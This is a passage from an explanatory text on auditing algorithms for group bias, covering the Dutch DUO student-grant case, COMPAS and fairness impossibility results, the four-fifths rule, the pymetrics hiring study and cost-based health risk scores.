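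Kurbucz shows that a regression on the probabilities can recover the true gap without knowing anybody's group. In the earlier example, the true selection rates are 60% and 40%. If half the people have a 75% chance of belonging to the first group and the other half have a 25% chance, the model will select 55% of the first half (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%) and 45% of the second. An auditor using labels would report a gap of 10 points. The regression accounts for the fact that the two halves differ by only 50 points in their chance of membership, and estimates the gap for a difference of 100 points, which is the true gap of 20 points.

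In general form, with *p* as the probability of membership and *X* as the other factors in the regression, the expected outcome is

E(outcome | *p*, *X*) = μ(*X*) + τ × *p*

Here μ(*X*) is the part that depends on the other factors, and τ is the gap between groups. With several groups, *p* and τ each have one entry for every group except the comparison group. Kurbucz proves that using labels multiplies these gaps by a matrix, which may distort one group's gap much more than another's. An auditor can calculate that matrix from the probabilities and the other factors before looking at any outcomes.

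Labels can also make a wrong answer look precise. In Kurbucz's main simulation, using labels produced a confidence interval (the range of uncertainty around an estimate) that was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

Using probabilities avoids the errors that labels add, but the method still depends on two conditions that an auditor cannot fully check without real group data. First, the probabilities must be accurate among people who are alike on the other factors, so that 75% of those given a 75% chance of belonging to the group do belong to it. Second, among people with the same true group and the same other factors, the average outcome must not vary with the probability. BISG can easily fail the second condition. In the insurance data, for example, the address affected both the probability and the premium, so an auditor would have to adjust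 carefully for location before using the method.

### The Dutch student-grant case

A national statistics office may already hold data on people's origins, which makes guessing unnecessary. Auditors used such data to measure the harm done by DUO, the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands.

Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. In 2024, vocational students living away from home received €296.51 a month, while those living at home received €90.85, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a points-based model to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Its staff wrote the rules by hand, relying on "experiences" and "common sense", instead of training a model on past cases.

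The model used three criteria that seem to have nothing to do with ethnicity: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The adjustment covered certain discrepancies between a student's registered ages. The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from home received 65 points for age and distance. Without an adjustment, the student's final score was 78 at the two lowest vocational levels but 52 at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so it would classify the vocational student as high risk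 but not the university student.

Employees then manually chose students for home visits, focusing on those with higher scores. They looked for further signs, such as living with a relative, and left out students in student housing. An outside firm carried out the visits, and DUO used its reports to decide whether to reclaim money or impose a fine.

In June 2023 journalists reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO, and that 367 of the students had a migration background. This was a strong warning, but it could not show how much more often DUO selected such students, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. The minister stopped the risk-based checks, replaced them with random ones and commissioned research. DUO had never recorded students' origins, so the first investigators had to work without that information. The consultancy PwC concluded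 that in areas where many residents had a migration background, DUO had probably checked students more often than the risk profile justified.

According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, Statistics Netherlands supplied better evidence on 6 May 2024, covering the origins of students at each stage of the checks for 2014, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022. The office released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual's origin. The data for 2014 and 2019 alone cover 298,882 students.

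The auditors compared students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent came from outside Europe. The model had rated the second group high risk twice as often. In the manual stage, employees had widened the disparity by selecting students from this group for home visits six times as often. The education ministry reported these results to parliament and said that the auditors had found no sign of deliberate bias by individual officials (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). It suggested that instructions such as the exemption for student housing could have contributed to the disparity.

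DUO had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which help test whether the disparity reflected a real difference in how often the groups abused the grant. In these samples, age and education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them in the model. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education. DUO could have discovered this years earlier if it had evaluated its model against the samples.

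### Apology and compensation

The Dutch government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. That October, a court in Overijssel rejected evidence from a home visit because of how DUO had selected the student. The ministry expected other courts to do the same. In November it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, affecting about 10,000 students. The reversals would cost more than €47 million, plus about €14 million for administration.

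The government accepted liability for further damages in April 2026. According to Ministerie van OCW (2026), about 12,000 students who were visited but not penalised will be offered €500 each. About 10,000 whom DUO penalised will be offered €2,000 plus interest, or can seek an individual assessment. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did abuse the grant, because the state can no longer rely on the evidence against them.

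In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop this kind of profiling altogether. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission recommended checking people at random or checking everyone, partly because the government would then be less likely to have to pay for such repairs.

### Searching for affected groups without group data

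Many auditors cannot get totals from a statistics office. Holstege and colleagues therefore used the DUO case to test an "unsupervised bias detection tool", which searches for groups that a model treats differently without using data on protected traits. Algorithm Audit offers the tool as free software and as a web application.

The auditor first chooses a measure of treatment. Holstege and colleagues used whether the model had rated a student high risk, since DUO had established the true living situation of only 3,179 students through manual review. The software starts with all students in one cluster and splits it in two, so that the students within each new cluster have similar characteristics. It then repeatedly takes the cluster in which treatment varies most and tries to split it, as long as neither part would be too small. The researchers ran this procedure on 80% of the students and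 used the other 20% to test whether the differences held up. Testing on the same students would make chance differences look real, because the procedure is designed to find clusters that differ.

For 2014, the researchers excluded students without a usable risk score and divided the remaining 214,599 into three clusters. They used totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

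| Cluster | Number of students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. The researchers found a similar pattern for 2019. In one cluster, the high-risk rate was 46% and the estimated share with a non-European background was 36%, compared with 17% and 14% in another.

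This test favours the tool. DUO's score depended almost entirely on the three characteristics the researchers used to form the clusters, so large differences in risk ratings between clusters were to be expected. The link with ethnicity was more informative, but the researchers could confirm it only with the official totals. Without those totals, an auditor would have learned that DUO's model singled out vocational students living near their parents. To see the link with ethnicity, the auditor would have needed to know or suspect that many of these students had a migration background.

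The clusters are also a poor substitute for the groups themselves. The estimates in the table imply that only about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the highest-risk cluster, while about half were in the middle one. If every student in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk rating, the rate would have been about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. The linked data showed a twofold difference between students with a non-European background and students of Dutch origin. The comparison groups are not identical, but we would expect a lower ratio when each cluster mixes students from both groups.

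## Comparing selections, errors and calibration between groups

A group-level test compares a model's selections, errors or calibration between groups. An auditor who knows each person's group can run one with little more than counting and division. The results are harder to interpret, because the same counts can support opposite complaints, and every gap has possible causes other than a faulty model.

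### Measures from one table of counts

Suppose a health insurer uses a model to select patients for a programme of extra care. An auditor runs the model on records from before the programme began. The label is whether a patient went into hospital during the following year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the label, selected | 210 | 120 |
| With the label, not selected | 90 | 80 |
| Without the label, selected | 70 | 60 |
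| Without the label, not selected | 630 | 740 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The standard measures are all fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the label ÷ everyone | 30% | 20% |
| Selection rate | people selected ÷ everyone | 28% | 18% |
| True positive rate | selected people with the label ÷ everyone with the label | 70% | 60% |
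| False positive rate | selected people without the label ÷ everyone without the label | 10% | 7.5% |
| Precision | selected people with the label ÷ everyone selected | 75% | 67% |

The impact ratio is 0.64 (18% ÷ 28%). Some authors report the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the true positive rate, and call precision the "positive predictive value".

The difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap between the groups, provided that the label means the same thing in both. A smaller share of group B went into hospital, so even a model that selected exactly the right patients would have an impact ratio of 0.67 (20% ÷ 30%). The low impact ratio alone is therefore not enough to show that the model selects too few members of group B.

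The gap in true positive rates is more worrying because it concerns only patients who were admitted to hospital. The model found 70% of them in group A but 60% in group B. Perhaps members of group B see doctors less often, so their records contain fewer warning signs. A more innocent explanation is that a larger share of their admissions followed accidents, which the model could not have predicted from their records.

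In this example, a false positive is extra care for somebody who turned out not to need it, so the higher rate benefits group A. If the model selected people for a fraud investigation, the same figures would mean it wrongly flagged members of group A more often. The gap may not reflect unfair treatment if more of group A's patients were at real risk but happened to stay well.

Precision depends on how far above the cut-off the selected patients are, as well as on the cut-off itself. If most of group A's selected patients have a 90% risk of going into hospital and most of group B's have a 60% risk, group B's precision will be lower even if every estimate is right and the cut-off is the same for both. So although the selected members of group B went into hospital less often, which seems to point in the opposite direction from the true positive rate, this doesn't by itself show that the model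 used a lower cut-off for them.

Overall accuracy does not show these differences. The model is right about 84% of group A and 86% of group B, although it misses more of the group B patients who needed help. It does well on group B mainly because most patients in that group lack the label, and patients without the label are easier for this model to classify.

Calibration concerns the scores behind the selections. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every value *s*,

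P(label | score = *s*, group A) = P(label | score = *s*, group B) = *s*

Some definitions leave out the last part and require only that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups. Auditors usually sort the scores into bands and compare the groups' outcome rates in each band. As a crude example, suppose the insurer's model gives a score of 0.72 to everyone it selects and 0.11 to everyone else. These scores are almost exactly right for the two groups combined, since 330 of the 460 selected patients (72%) and 170 of the other 1,540 (11%) went into hospital. But among patients who scored 0.72, the rate was 75% in group A and 67% in group B, so the score understates the risk for group A and overstates it for group B. The model may lack an input that matters more for one group, or one group's health may have changed since the developer collected the training data.

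### The COMPAS dispute

A model generally cannot pass all these tests when base rates differ between groups. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

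The journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched court records for new offences over the following two years. They counted every score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, which produce these rates:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
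| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated Black people higher risk almost twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that precision was similar for both groups. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated.

The two sides' figures are compatible. Suppose 100 members of each group reoffend and a model flags 60 of them in each group. If its precision is 60% for both groups, it must also flag 40 people in each group who do not reoffend. A group with a base rate of 50% contains 100 people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%. A group with a base rate of 40% contains 150, so its false positive rate is 27%. In this example, the false positive rates must differ because the base rates differ while precision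 and true positive rates are equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed this relation as a formula, where *p* is the base rate:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

The formula also splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants, the product of 1.63 for the difference in base rates, 1.38 for the higher true positive rate and 0.85 for the slightly higher precision.

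A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal, but that measure may become much worse for one group. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision for both groups and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to that for White defendants, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% in the real data. In some cases Chouldechova would prefer to equalise the error rates and let precision differ, which a court could do by using a separate cut-off for each group.

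### Why no better score would have settled it

Changing the cut-off shared by all groups does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds a gap in error rates at every cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Let *x* be the average score of people with the label and *y* the average score of people without it, and suppose that both averages are the same in groups A and B. Because a calibrated score must average out at the base rate, each group has

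*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

*p*(A) − *p*(B) = [*p*(A) − *p*(B)] × (*x* − *y*)

If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must equal 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everybody with the label must score 1 and everybody else 0. All the conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting every condition only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

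Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, note that researchers on educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove a broader result: if the data for two groups differ at all, a model that passes any finite list of fairness tests will fail some other test. Passing every possible test is a very strict standard, since the failed test may pick up a difference that has nothing to do with the decision. But the result means that an auditor cannot certify a model as fair by adding more tests, and needs to decide which errors would do the most harm.

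*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers some guidance on which measure matters most for a given decision. For a screening test that leads to further checks, equal false negative rates may matter most, because a missed patient gets none. For detention, locking up somebody who would not have offended is the more serious error, so equal false positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a calibrated score.

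A gap can thus be mathematically unavoidable and still hurt people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. For people who do not reoffend, the difference between groups in average penalty is

(maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If the two penalties were 12 months apart, Black defendants in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend would receive an average of 2.6 extra months. Other recorded characteristics did not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk rating, and still had 1.72 times the odds after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

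One way around the conflict is to calibrate the scores and separately equalise the error rates of the decisions based on them. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar found conditions under which this is possible. This solution gives up equal precision, so a developer who adopts it could not use Northpointe's defence of COMPAS.

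*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its COMPAS dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Both sides also relied on recorded offences, and none of their calculations can detect label bias in those records.

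### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates are the easiest measure to audit because they require no label. The 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio comes from the four-fifths rule, which treats any lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact" on the less selected group. The rule is part of American guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted them in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how the ratio has since become a general convention in fairness research.

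The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027.

The ratio can also mislead as a statistic. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio of 0.92 passes the rule comfortably, even though the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. If it accepts 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.5, but the rates differ by one percentage point. When people are selected for a burden, such as an investigation, the most selected group is the one at risk, so an auditor who applies the rule mechanically will look for harm to the wrong group. Reporting the selection rates alongside the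 ratio avoids most of these mistakes.

### Chance, small groups and repeated tests

Even a model that treats two groups identically will rarely select exactly the same share of each. A common way to judge whether a gap could be chance is to calculate

*z* = (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) ÷ √[*s* × (1 − *s*) × (1/*n*(A) + 1/*n*(B))]

Here *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the two groups' selection rates, *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of people in each group, and *s* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the underlying rates were equal, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually call such a result significant.

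In the insurer's data, *z* is 5.3 for the selection rates. The same formula works for the other measures if *n* counts only the people in the measure's denominator, such as those with the label for the true positive rate. *z* is then 2.3 for the true positive rates, 1.9 for precision and 1.7 for the false positive rates. The last two gaps could therefore be due to chance by the usual standard, even with 1,000 people in each group.

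With 100 people in each group and the same rates, *z* for the selection rates would fall to 1.7. The impact ratio would still be 0.64, but the auditor could no longer rule out chance. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, especially when the groups are small. If an employer uses a model to assess 30 people from each of two groups and it selects 18 from one, the gap is significant only if it selects 10 or fewer from the other, an impact ratio of 0.56 or less. A model with a true ratio of 0.7 would therefore usually pass the significance test.

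When groups are very large, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 60% and 59% give a *z* of 4.6, although few people would consider the gap important. Auditors therefore often require a gap to be both significant and large enough to matter, for example by combining the *z* test with the four-fifths rule.

An auditor who runs many tests will also find some significant gaps by chance. At the 5% level, 100 tests of a perfectly even-handed model produce about five false alarms on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. It uses each test's *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

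5% × rank ÷ number of tests

The auditor then finds the highest rank at which the *p*-value is no larger than this limit, and reports that gap and every gap ranked before it. If five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Four of the results are significant on their own, but only the first three remain significant after the correction.

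### How combining people hides gaps

Comparing outcomes by race and by sex separately can miss harm to people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a model selects 60% of White men, 40% of White women, 40% of Black men and 60% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men, women, White people and Black people all have a selection rate of 50%, but Black men and White women are selected two-thirds as often as White men and Black women.

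Testing every combination of sex, race and age can expose gaps that affect only some combinations, but the groups soon become very small. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each. The auditor also has to correct for many more tests, which makes a real gap harder to detect.

Pooling different decisions can hide gaps in the same way. In this example, an employer uses one vendor's models to screen applicants for two jobs:

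| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs combined | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant (|*z*| = 2.9). The combined figures show perfect parity even though group A applicants are at a disadvantage for the first job.

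Pooling two jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither. Suppose the model for one job accepts 60% of applicants from each group and the model for the other accepts 20%. If 800 members of group A apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while group B does the reverse, the combined selection rates are 52% for A and 28% for B. The impact ratio is 0.54, although each model selects both groups at the same rate. An auditor who finds a pooled gap should check each job before attributing the gap to the models, and may also want to ask why the groups apply for different jobs.

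### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* how much pooling can conceal. They analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened all the applications and provided the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

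Applicants to pymetrics clients play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The proxy label is whether somebody already works there. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which is about 58% of applicants for the average position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, since employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to consider them further.

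Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers did not try to guess the race of the others. They tested positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. In each position, they compared every racial group with the group that had the highest selection rate, and recorded adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Their main results use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

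| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

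Position-level tests showed adverse impact that the pooled rates did not. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black people. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied for at least one position with adverse impact against their own group. In the pooled data, Black applicants' rate was 0.90 times that of White applicants and Asian applicants' was 0.91 times, ratios that look acceptable. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled results of this kind and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

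If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. The correction matters especially for Hispanic applicants, reducing the number of positions from 46 to 6. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because a regulator may investigate a single employer.

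Even grouping similar jobs hid much of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical occupations, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the overall ratio for any race fell below 0.8.

In an interview for Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs, and said they found roughly this pattern. The table suggests that dilution mattered at least as much as this kind of cancelling out. If many positions had strongly favoured Black or Asian applicants over White ones, they should have shown adverse impact against White applicants, but very few did. It seems more likely that large gaps in some positions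 were diluted by many positions with small gaps or none.

New York City's audit guidance appears to tell auditors to combine data from different positions and employers, which could hide gaps between groups. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately.

### Race and sex together

The results for combined traits look worse at first sight. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against applicants of the same race and sex. Tests of sex alone had found adverse impact in very few positions, 17 against women and one against men.

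Part of the increase arises because splitting each racial group by sex creates more groups, and the highest selection rate among many groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few. Each group therefore tends to be compared with a higher rate. The pooled selection rate for Black women was 53.0%, slightly above the 52.5% for all Black applicants, even though their average impact ratio was lower. The tests also found adverse impact against Black women in 56 positions, compared with 82 for Black applicants as a whole. The figures therefore do not show that the models treated Black women worse than Black men.

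### Rejection by every employer

Finding out whether different employers reject the same people requires data on applicants across several positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them, more than expected if each decision were independent. They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

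Some employers used the same pymetrics model, and applicants' game results stayed on file for up to 330 days, so a second application often involved no new assessment. To see whether some people had no chance, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

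### What the hiring data leave open

The study covers one vendor that used games, so its results may not apply to software that reads CVs. The four-fifths rule has legal force only in the United States, and many applicants lived elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they left out people who had not reported their race, as well as positions where too few people had. The missing answers may also have made the selection rates too high or too low.

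Adverse impact does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps, or establish what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the employees whose results trained the models were not very diverse. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*).

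The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could compare only selection rates. An employer has the same problem, since it never sees the work of people it turns away. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the model recommends, and see how they fare.

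## Checking the label against an independent measure

Calibration and error rates are normally computed against the recorded label, which may itself be biased. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies fairness methods to working systems, notes that papers often acknowledge this possibility but rarely measure the bias. Doing so requires a reference measure collected independently of the label.

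### The equal-score test

The central test for label bias asks whether people with the same score are equally ill, equally likely to offend or equally good at the job, whichever group they belong to. The auditor sorts people by the model's score and compares the average of the reference measure between groups at each score. If *R* is the score, *Y* is the reference measure and E stands for the average, the model passes when

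E[*Y* | *R*, group A] = E[*Y* | *R*, group B]

This is the calibration check from the previous section with the reference measure as *Y* instead of the label. It helps to run both checks. If the groups differ on both the label and the reference measure, the model may lack an input that matters more for one group. If they differ only on the reference measure, the problem is more likely to be the label.

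The auditor has to compare people with equal scores because the groups may really differ in average health. When one group is sicker, a good model gives its members higher scores, and the health gap disappears among people with the same score. The score bands should also be narrow. In a band from 0.5 to 1, one group's members might cluster near the top and the other's near the bottom, which would create a health gap even if the model scored everyone accurately.

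Reference measures are often expensive, so an auditor may have them for only a small sample. Suppose that, within one band, 50% of group B and 40% of group A are seriously ill. With 200 people from each group, the *z* formula in the previous section gives *z* = 2.0 for that gap, which is barely significant.

### A health-care model that predicted costs

The best-known use of the test is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply models of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study used the model's inputs, scores and later outcomes for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared 6,079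 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The model calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. It was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was total medical cost.

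As their main reference measure, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the model was trying to predict.

| Compared at equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

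The model was well calibrated on cost, so an auditor who checked it only against its own label would have found little wrong. But it was clearly miscalibrated on health. Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than White patients with equal scores.

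Black patients were selected at a higher rate than White patients, but they were so much sicker that even this rate was too low. They had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, counted in patient-years, but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so White patients were selected at only 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. Applying the four-fifths rule mechanically would therefore have wrongly suggested harm to White patients.

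The explanation is that the health system spent less on Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients, and $1,144 less after the researchers adjusted for the specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

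### What a different label would change

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation. The researchers compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the model had to predict, so the result measures the size of the problem. A real model has to work from earlier records and could not be expected to match it.

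A separate experiment gives a better idea of what retraining can achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, again without race. The models differed only in their label, which was total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The team then examined the patients above the 97th percentile in the remaining third.

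| Label used for training | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of chronic conditions captured | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but 41% more of the chronic conditions. Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a hospital cannot choose a label from the table alone. Avoidable costs may be the best label if the programme is mainly meant to prevent emergencies, but chronic conditions are a better one if it is meant to manage chronic illness.

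Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the same number of patients had been chosen at random from each score level, the share of Black patients would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level had been chosen, it would have been 26.9%.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The change was easy to make because the company already had the health data it needed, but not every developer does.

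### Cost-based scores since 2019

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a 2024 review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, still describes predicting costs as a common strategy for choosing patients for extra care. Some developers also still check for bias in a way that the 2019 model would have passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, assesses bias in its cost predictions by comparing predicted with observed costs for each racial group. That test is reasonable if the prediction will be used to set a budget, but it cannot reveal the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found if the prediction will be used to decide who needs help.

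Other work has moved away from raw costs. The consulting firm Milliman tested its risk models with measures similar to those in the 2019 study. It had left past costs out of the inputs to avoid raising the scores of patients who received too much care. Leaving out features can help even when the label stays the same, if those features mainly predict errors in the label. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes a different approach for the formula that sets payments to private Medicare plans, which insure older Americans. Researchers defined fairer spending targets for disadvantaged groups and designed the formula to meet them instead of simply reproducing past spending.

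The Framingham Risk Score, an early risk calculator, used too narrow a label because it predicted only coronary heart disease. Coots and colleagues explain that Black Americans have higher rates of heart failure, which the score did not count, so it could understate their overall risk of cardiovascular disease. Later researchers added heart failure to the label, but the widely used pooled cohort equations omitted it again. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include it.

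### Choosing a reference measure

The equal-score test is only as reliable as its reference measure. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating health-care models before use, sets three conditions for that measure. It must not be calculated from the training label or the features used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services. It must also come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the framework treats the result as a reason to find a better measure, not as a pass or fail.

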